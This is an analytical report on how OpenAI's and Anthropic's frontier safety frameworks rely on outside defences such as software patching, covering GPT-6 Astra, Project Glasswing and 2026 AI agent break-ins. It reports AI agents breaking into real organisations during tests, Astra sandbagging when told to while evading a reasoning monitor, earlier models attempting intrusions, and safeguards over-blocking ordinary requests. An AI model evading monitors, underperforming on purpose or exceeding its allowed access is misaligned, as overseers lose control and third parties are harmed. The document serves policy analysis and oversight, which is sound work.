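The framework's most explicit judgement about society's defences is in the entry for Critical biological capability. A model reaches this level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can carry out the full process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI warns that the spread of such an ability could kill millions of people, "with few available societal safeguards". The weakness of outside defences is a reason for more caution here, and a developer that takes this view of pandemics can hardly cite vaccines as a reason to release the same model.

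In cybersecurity, the thresholds themselves include assumptions about defences. A model can reach High by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". To reach Critical, it must find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets. These conditions all depend on how well others have protected the target, so a model of the same ability could stop meeting them if the owners of computer systems improved their defences. A model that can attack only badly protected systems might never meet them, although real utilities may run such systems. Some of these models could still reach High through its alternative condition, which is automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

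OpenAI also gives itself duties towards society's defences. When a model reaches High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI is to contribute to better cyberdefence policies and tools, and when one reaches Critical biological capability, to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. These duties appear in the same column as security controls and misuse safeguards, but OpenAI attaches no amount, deadline or test of success to them, so a small grant for one emergency drill would arguably count. The pandemic duty also starts late. It applies only once a model can already help create a new pathogen, and countries can't build up vaccine production in a few weeks.

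The framework's appendix describes how OpenAI might show that it has dealt with misuse. For every plausible known route to severe harm, it would support at least one of three claims:

- Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model.
- Usage monitoring: OpenAI catches or stops users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who can use the model will not misuse it in the relevant way.

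Of the safeguards listed, usage monitoring comes closest to relying on outsiders. Its suggested measures include better channels to law enforcement, and a referral helps only if the police act on it. The list does not include a claim that hospitals would cope.

OpenAI calls the examples illustrative, and the main text refers to safeguards that "either exist or should be implemented", so OpenAI could perhaps add an outside defence. It would then have to measure that defence and set a minimum level for it, as it does for its own safeguards. For software patching, the measure might be the share of serious flaws that vendors fix within a week, and the vendors would have to supply the data. A measured minimum of this kind would be a much better standard for resilience claims than the one the scope test implies.

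Even so, OpenAI's overall standard is vague. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the second version, objects that the framework is not much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. The vagueness also makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI is counting on defences outside the company. If a company has to get risk below a published figure, a reviewer can ask which defences went into the estimate. A judgement that risk is "sufficiently" low could rest on a good deal of unstated optimism about hospitals and software patching.

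### How persuasion left the tracked list

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category from the second version of its framework. It said that the risks do not fit its criteria and its definition of severe harm, and that many of them "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work with C2PA, a group that develops a standard for recording where digital content comes from, and to its support for Florida and California bills on the same subject. OpenAI still bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it still investigates influence operations.

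The first reason could be enough by itself. A manipulated election may kill nobody, and its cost is hard to express in dollars, so it could fail the severity criterion even in a country with no defences. But OpenAI does not explain which criterion persuasion fails, and its remark about societal solutions could be read to mean that someone else is responsible for the problem.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised that reading in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but writes that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook." He thinks that society, even if it had prepared in advance, could not cope with a model at the Critical level in the framework's first version, where a model's content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. He takes the same view of the High level, roughly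 the skill of a person able to bring about change across a whole country, and would leave only medium risks to society and to other teams at OpenAI. He also argues that the point of a preparedness framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

The measures OpenAI named support his objection. A provenance record can show that a photograph came from an image generator, but it does not protect someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot and finds it convincing. One reply is that persuasiveness need not be harmful. Fortune (2025) mentions research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But this is also evidence that chatbots can change what people believe, and someone could use them to promote conspiracy theories instead.

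Mowshowitz is right that a developer still has a duty to measure its own model even if societal defences are needed. Testing for a capability commits OpenAI to much less than holding back a release does. OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a research category, as it did with nuclear capabilities.

OpenAI partly brought persuasion back a year later in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. This separate document explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of its four risk categories is "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and influence operations. The document sets three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks and weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing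 models beforehand.

OpenAI now does this monitoring itself, but it still has not published a level of persuasive ability that would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so persuasion is still outside the policy that OpenAI uses for those risks.

### The marginal-risk clause

A company can also discount a risk because a rival has already created it. Under section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust the level of its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it. OpenAI's safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's, and OpenAI must share information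 to support that claim. Fortune reported criticism of this provision when the framework's second version came out.

The argument for the clause is that if attackers can switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, strict safeguards achieve little and still hinder legitimate users, including people who defend computer systems. However, the marginal risk of a release can fall either because a downstream defence has made the world safer or because a reckless rival has made it more dangerous.

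The first condition is therefore the important one, but it is ambiguous because "meaningfully" could refer to a proportional or an absolute increase. Suppose expected deaths are 1,000 a year, and a rival's unguarded model raises them to 3,000. OpenAI's model would add 100 with strict safeguards and 400 with weaker ones. After the rival's release, weakening the safeguards raises the total from 3,100 to 3,400, about 10%. Without the rival, it would raise the total from 1,100 to 1,400, or 27%, though the additional deaths are 300 in both cases. If "meaningfully" refers to proportions, the more harm the rival causes, the more OpenAI may add. A fixed limit on additional deaths would avoid this.

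Elsewhere, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline. Its High threshold for biology compares a novice using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 cannot make OpenAI's model seem less capable. The baseline moves at the next stage, when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group then considers the risk from other companies' deployments, even if nobody has invoked section 4.3. The framework makes that risk an explicit factor in the decision but does not do the same for the state of society's defences, so a shortage of vaccines counts only if someone has included it in the threat model.

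The requirement to stay above the rival limits a race to the bottom. If two companies both followed the clause, the first could lower its standards to just above the second's, but the second could not then use the clause to lower its own. A third company with no such policy could still lower its standards and so allow both to lower theirs.

The argument about switching also applies only to misuse. If OpenAI's own agents broke into a hospital's network, the fact that attackers could have used another company's model would not help the hospital. But the clause covers the safeguards for a whole "capability area", and in cybersecurity these include safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer and users don't intend).

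The clause's standard of proof may also be hard to meet. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in late 2026, OpenAI complained that it was increasingly making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. A company in that position could rarely confirm that a rival's safeguards were worse, unless the rival had released its model's weights or publicly described its safeguards.

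### Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed the five criteria in its scope test. Meta starts with the catastrophes it wants to prevent and then assesses whether a model would enable them. Outside defences fit naturally into this approach because they partly determine whether an attack becomes a catastrophe. The weakness, as in OpenAI's scope test, is that an assumption about defences can settle the answer before anyone has tested the model.

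OpenAI also says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's capabilities report covers what the model can do, and its safeguards report covers the measures against each route to harm. Neither report has a set place for evidence about hospitals or software vendors.

Google DeepMind gives outside defences a more visible role. Its approach to misuse includes "societal readiness", which means using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by patching critical infrastructure faster. Such work could raise the ability an attacker needs. A developer would still have to show that the patches were in place before release to count this work in a safety case.

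### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply its framework to a Critical model in 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it was still developing. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

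The evidence for the rating came partly from well-defended targets. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. In a hardened operating system, it found a way to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. Assuming that software was patched could not have kept Astra below the threshold, because it had succeeded against hardened software.

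If a model reaches the Critical level, the second version of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

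OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, stopped some training for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls. *Path to Astra* describes what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve. They must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets, and rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It is debatable whether this amounts to a specified standard, because it sets no measurable level for the safeguards to reach.

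OpenAI nevertheless concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It based this on several weeks of strengthening and testing its own protections:

- Refusals: on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.
- Misuse monitoring: classifiers look for cyber abuse, and accounts that seem risky face stricter refusals.
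- Alignment: in simulated tests with tempting security systems to break into, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did.
- Misalignment monitoring: other systems check Astra's reasoning and actions, and can stop it automatically.
- Restricted access: only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber capabilities at first.

All five are measures that OpenAI runs. The opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, makes seven points about the model's capabilities and behaviour and OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI does not cite faster patching or any other outside defence there as a reason why the release is safe. The reasons it gives for the release in this summary and in *Path to Astra* do not explicitly include society's resilience.

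The system card also contains evidence that one of OpenAI's own layers has become weaker. When testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also found that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra does so. OpenAI stresses that its own findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. If monitoring becomes less reliable, safety will depend more on the people who run the systems that a misaligned model might attack, whether or not a safety case mentions them.

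In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI writes that helping defenders find and fix vulnerabilities "remains a central pillar of our safety approach". The refusal rate comes from a test, but OpenAI gives no figures for how many flaws defenders have fixed with its models, how quickly, or how much this reduces the chance of a successful attack. Because the statement about defenders is in the part of the post about protection against cyber abuse, a reader could easily take it as one more reason to think the risk is low.

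The pillar was also largely a plan at the time of the release. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would initially create more friction than it wanted and could interrupt defensive work. Most defenders would have to wait for wider access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The strict safeguards that supported the release decision therefore delayed some of the help that the pillar promised. (Anthropic, by contrast, gave selected defenders early access to a model through Project Glasswing.)

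Even when a model finds flaws for defenders, someone else has to fix them. During one of OpenAI's evaluations, Astra found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On 1 September, OpenAI was still reporting them to the maintainers.

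## Project Glasswing and the claim that software will be patched in time

Someone has to confirm flaws like the two that Astra found in Chrome, then write and release fixes, and users have to install them. A safety case that relies on patching assumes that all this happens before attackers get a model able to find the same flaws. Reviewers have no public record for checking such a claim about most downstream defences, but they have a partial one for patching. Since May 2026, Anthropic has published a count of the flaws its models find in open-source software and of how many the maintainers have fixed.

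### The decision to let defenders go first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to release the model to the public, but would give access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

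The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. The maintainers had patched both flaws by the time of the announcement.

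Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted the owners of important software to find its flaws first. Restricting access is a safeguard because Anthropic controls it (OpenAI later restricted Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities in a similar way). The resilience claim is that the partners and everyone downstream of them will use the head start to fix their software. Anthropic doubted from the beginning that the head start would be long enough. It wrote that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months.

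The programme grew quickly. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 6 October, Anthropic moved the members into one of three access tiers that security professionals can apply for. By December, vetted security teams in the American public sector could use a newer version, Mythos 5.2, through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

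### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

A flaw in open-source software goes through five steps:

1. Discovery: the model scans the code and produces a candidate, which may or may not be a real flaw.
2. Triage: one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and rates its severity.
3. Disclosure: Anthropic or the firm reports the flaw privately to the maintainers. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes first.
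4. Patch: the maintainers write a fix and release it.
5. Installation: everyone who runs the software updates it.

Triage is slow because a suspected vulnerability can look dangerous but be harmless. *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects, gives the example of software that already requires full administrator rights, so its ability to perform an administrator's actions is not a vulnerability. The foundation says evaluating one report can take hours or days.

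A patch protects people only once it is installed, but installation is the step with the least data. Anthropic (2026) ends its public count at the fourth step and warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. The security firm SRLabs argues that success should be measured by lower risk in deployed systems, which requires downstream users to adopt the fix.

Users can have good reasons to delay installing a patch. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes a Microsoft security update from April 2026 that failed to install on many servers and could send others, including the machines that handle a company's logins, into a restart loop. Microsoft had to issue emergency fixes. Testing each patch for a week before installing it is sensible, but it leaves the network exposed for that week.

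The private period between disclosure and publication can also end without warning. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the research firm Calif went public early with a serious Java flaw on 17 November because the details had leaked. The same thing had happened to the firm a month earlier with a flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on. The Java developers released fixes that afternoon. Users then had to replace Java everywhere it was installed, including in every container image (a packaged copy of an application and the software it needs), and the tools that usually look for outdated components could not detect the problem. An AI developer that measured only the time to a patch would rate this response as nearly perfect, because that measure leaves out the work users still had to do.

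### The count in May 2026

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in an update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. The outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and of high or critical severity. The model was therefore good at identifying real flaws but worse at rating their severity. If the same rates held for the rest of the 6,202, the scan had found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity.

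In a separate count, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. The 530 are not a subset of the 1,094, because they include some flaws that Anthropic reported without checking, at the maintainers' request. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. The patched share was lower across all severities, at 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects, or 6%, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

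Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. It was early in the 90-day window, so more fixes would come. Anthropic was probably missing some patches, because maintainers don't always announce security fixes. And maintainers were overloaded, even at what Anthropic considered a slow pace of disclosure. Some had asked it to slow down so that they had time to design patches. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large volumes of reports, so maintainers' capacity to patch also limits how fast Anthropic discloses vulnerabilities.

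Anthropic also said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average may cover only completed patches, because an unfixed flaw has no repair time to include. If so, it leaves out the 86% of flaws that had not been patched.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. The disclosure convention gives Anthropic a reason to withhold the details. Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that readers can later check that it has not changed the details. But outsiders can't judge a finding until its disclosure window closes.

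Companies that own their code fixed it much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Security, a tool built on Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Birchtree's blog post *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company can tell its own engineers to make a change, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. A resilience claim about Firefox could therefore be reasonable even though the same claim about open-source software in general is not.

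### What the later counts add

The 90-day window for everything reported by 22 May closed in August, so later figures test Anthropic's first explanation.

| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The explanation was partly right, since the share doubled. But almost nine in ten reports were still open in November. Some of these were recent, and some did not describe real flaws, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check.

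Patching has been slow compared with the backlog. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patches on Anthropic's dashboard in early September, so maintainers were adding roughly 100 a month. At that rate, they would need more than three and a half years to clear the 4,458 reports open in November, even if Anthropic sent no new ones. This figure shows the size of the backlog and is not a forecast, because maintainers may reasonably decide never to fix the least important bugs and AI models may get better at writing patches.

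Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, and his own count of fixes is much lower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes, with only 15 added since September. That figure comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings that does not match the totals on its dashboard. The ledger figure is probably too low. Garrity traced 442 entries in the public register of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, although an entry doesn't prove that a patch exists. Whether the number is 217 or 629 hardly matters for a safety case, because both are small next to 5,087.

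Duplicates add to the maintainers' work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports. In November the count fell to 3,225. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic attributes the fall to duplicates, which it had stopped counting, and to some findings it had withdrawn. A maintainer may have spent a day on a report before Anthropic noticed that it was a duplicate.

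The largest counts of flaws found are the least informative for a resilience claim, which depends on the share of flaws fixed. According to unwire.hk, some Glasswing participants self-reported a combined total of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic did not publish how severe these flaws were or what share had been fixed.

### Moving the work to maintainers

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. At one working day each, the other 31,590 would take one person about 140 years to review. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which bypasses this queue by sending the model's findings directly to enrolled projects without human review.

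The first evidence about its quality seems contradictory. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers assessed 97 findings that an early version had rated high or critical. By Anthropic's account, 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, received 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email and confirmed only five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one gave advice that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

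The two results are compatible because the samples differ. The test covered only findings rated high or critical, while the scanner had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low and one as medium. Curl had also recently tightened its criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic had earlier found a flaw in curl that the project rated as high severity, which is why Stenberg thought joining would be useful. The results suggest that the serious findings are worth a maintainer's time and that many of the others need only small repairs.

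Small repairs still take time. Some of the scanner's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Almost two weeks after the email arrived, eleven of the reported bugs were still open. In *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that the project was struggling to find time for development amid all the vulnerability reports.

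Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This spares overloaded maintainers, but it also reserves the fastest route to a fix for the projects that need it least. Money could help the others. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, points to $12.5 million in grants that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others funded in March 2026 to help maintainers sort and fix reports.

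### How dangerous the open flaws are

A backlog of bugs would not be an obstacle to a safety case if the bugs were harmless. Garrity found that, among findings assessed by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. He also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 registered flaws, which he takes as evidence against Anthropic's warnings.

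The severity gap is a good reason to discount Anthropic's headline numbers. The exploitation figure is weaker evidence, because it would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, which is the purpose of the programme. It also covers only flaws with a public record, so it leaves out any that attackers with a comparable model might find among the tens of thousands of unreviewed candidates, or in software that nobody has scanned.

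### The adaptation buffer

Whether a fix is in time depends on when attackers get the same capability. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner named the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". Toner argued that trying to stop capabilities from spreading is unlikely to work for long because the cost of reproducing them falls. She argued that society should use the buffer to prepare.

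Several estimates suggest the buffer is short. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by about four months. AISI estimated in July that the lag on cyber tasks was four to seven months. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and that those companies could release them without safeguards.

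At the average lags for past models, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived four or seven months after the April announcement, in early August or early November. By early November, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws. The averages don't show that an equivalent existed by then, but a developer that wanted to rely on patching would have had to plan for one.

A four-month buffer is long enough for a flaw that is triaged promptly. If triage takes a week, the patch two weeks and installation a month, users are safe in under two months. The buffer is too short for a flaw that waits half a year for triage, and it does little for customers of vendors that release updates infrequently. Under a quarterly schedule, a fix that is ready just after one release waits almost three months for the next. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates in spring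 2026, which cuts that wait to one month. IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026) reports on a memo in which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that existing patch cycles were not built for this environment and that attackers would benefit disproportionately.

Each new model may also require a new round of patching. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* reports that Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's internal test. One security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. Software patched against everything one model can find may still have bugs that the next model finds, so a safety case for a new model can't simply reuse its predecessor's patching record.

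### Devices that nobody updates

Some machines will never be patched, however long the buffer is. WolfSSL, a library for encrypted communication, runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that let an attacker forge certificates and so host a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The wolfSSL developers fixed their library, but a device benefits only if its manufacturer builds the fix into an update and the owner installs it. If the manufacturer has closed down, or never included a way to update the device, the flaw remains for as long as the device is in use.

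Attackers still target old software. In November 2026, an attacker put malicious code into scripts from Optimizely, whose software tests variations of web pages. The code reached the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC and HSBC. According to Hackaday, it sent visitors with older iPhones and iPads to tools that attack versions of Apple's mobile operating system from 2018 to 2023. The attacker evidently expected enough people to be running software at least three years old.

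Average patching rates can overstate protection. Suppose 950 of 1,000 water utilities have installed a fix. An attacker who wants to damage one particular utility has a 5% chance of finding it vulnerable, but an attacker willing to damage any utility can scan the internet for the 50 that remain unpatched. In the uplift formula, the same patching rate greatly lowers the first attacker's chance of success and barely lowers the second's. A safety case would have to specify which kind of attacker it covers.

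Anthropic recommends that defenders also use measures that do not depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second login factor and detailed logs. A developer would have better reason to count these measures in a safety case than to count patches, because they can help against flaws that nobody has found yet. They help little on devices that no one manages.

### The public databases behind patching

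To install the right fixes, a company has to know which flaws affect its software, and it usually learns this from public records. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, so that vendors, researchers and security tools all use the same name for it. America's standards agency, NIST, then adds details to these records in its National Vulnerability Database, a process called enrichment.

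NIST can no longer enrich every CVE record. It enriched over 42,000 in 2025 and announced in spring 2026 that it could not keep up with new ones. It still lists them all, but gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, software that the federal government uses, and software it has identified as critical. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVE records in 2026 by early November, more than twice as many as NIST enriched in 2025. The priorities are sensible, but a clinic running a niche medical program may now have to work out for itself whether a new entry matters.

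The programme has also come close to losing its funding. In April 2025, MITRE, the non-profit that runs CVE, warned that its contract with the American government was about to expire. The government's cybersecurity agency extended the contract at the last moment. Software firms worldwide use the same identifiers, so a lapse would have made coordination harder for all of them at the same time. An estimate that treats each company's patching as independent misses this kind of failure. A developer could list continued CVE funding as an assumption in its safety case, and a reviewer could check it every year.

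Of the 75 serious flaws that maintainers had patched by May, 65 had a public advisory. A user who waits for an advisory before updating would have missed the fixes for the other ten.

### What the release of Claude Fable 5 relied on

A few weeks before it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026, Anthropic said that no company's safeguards were yet strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview. It said it would release such models once it had developed "the far stronger safeguards we need", and repeated on 2 June that it had yet to develop them. It set no condition about patches, such as a minimum share of reported flaws that maintainers had to fix first.

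This makes it likely that the release relied on safeguards, and the design of later versions supports that reading. TecnoAndroid explains that Fable 5.2, which is open to anyone, and Mythos 5.2, which is limited to selected partners, share a base model. The main difference is that Fable has added protections that block high-risk activities such as writing exploits. When Fable detects such a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. If Anthropic thought that defenders had fixed enough software to make those abilities harmless, it would have little reason to block them.

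Relying on safeguards was more defensible because Anthropic can test its own classifiers before a release and tighten them afterwards, but it can't make volunteers write patches. But the safeguards also get in defenders' way. Fable 5.1 sometimes treated an ordinary request to log in to a cloud server as high-risk. Anthropic says the next version has about 60% fewer unnecessary blocks on cybersecurity requests.

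If someone gets around Fable's safeguards, patching is the next line of defence. With 14% of reported serious flaws patched in May, Anthropic could have claimed very little credit for patching across open-source software as a whole. It might have justified some credit for particular products, such as Firefox, where the owner had fixed the flaws and could show that users had installed the update.

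### Whether an open-weight release can offset its own danger

Supporters of open-weight models sometimes cite defenders' results in this record to argue for release. They say that if anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos, every company, hospital and volunteer could scan their own code without applying to an access programme, and that this would help defenders enough to offset the help the release gives attackers. These supporters go further than Bernardi and colleagues, who suggest that a society that has already adapted could tolerate open release, because they expect the release itself to cause the adaptation.

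The argument has some support. Booz Allen, a consulting firm in the Glasswing programme, says one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members at its June expansion. A company that owns its code and employs engineers to fix it could be lacking mainly access to a capable model.

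For open-source software, the patching figures count against the argument. A free model would produce more findings, and maintainers already have more than they can handle. Attackers would also benefit sooner, because they need one working exploit, while defenders are unprotected until someone has written the patch and users have installed it.

The long-run effect of an open release on harm depends heavily on the share of flaws that defenders fix. Suppose, as an invented example, that attacks through software flaws do 10 units of harm a month, and an open release doubles the harm from every unfixed flaw. For three months the harm is 20 units a month, which adds 30 units. If defenders using the same model have by then fixed 60% of the flaws, the harm falls to 8 units a month, and this reduction offsets the added 30 units after another 15 months. If they have fixed only half, the harm returns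 to 10 units a month and the added harm is never offset. If they have fixed 12%, the harm falls only to 17.6 units a month.

The comparison should also account for what defenders would have without the release. Glasswing members and approved security professionals can already use the restricted models, and everyone else can use public models that find many flaws. Open weights benefit defenders only to the extent that they improve on this existing access. Releasing them also adds danger, in part because no one can recall the copies.

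Delaying the release would make it more likely that software is patched in time. A developer could keep the weights private until users of named products had installed a stated share of the fixes, and reviewers could check that condition before the release. But the safety case would then rely on patches already installed, and the developer would no longer need to argue that the release itself strengthens defenders.

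## Who detected and contained the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Patching helps before an attack, but once an intruder is inside a network, the harm depends on how soon somebody notices and what they can do about it. A developer who wants to rely on outsiders to limit that harm needs evidence that they notice intrusions. AI companies accidentally produced some in 2026, when their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step) broke into real organisations during internal tests. These organisations had no part in the tests and no warning of them.

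The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic put on their public models. This makes the incidents more useful for assessing resilience claims, which matter most when the developer's own safeguards are missing or have failed. The table lists the main cases the two companies have acknowledged.

| Victim | Break-in | First to notice | Developer knew | Developer told victim | What ended it |
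|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face cut network access |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | No known intervention |
| Company whose database Claude Opus 4.7 opened | April or later | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July | No known intervention |
| Security company that ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package | April or later | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July | A software registry removed the package, which stopped further downloads |
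| Company that an Anthropic research model attacked | April or later | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July | The model stopped by itself |

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported on 16 July that an intruder had got into part of its production systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Language models that sort its security alerts had picked out a set of related signals. Its staff then removed the intruder, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose it was.

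OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its monitoring raised an alert about agents misbehaving inside its own network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

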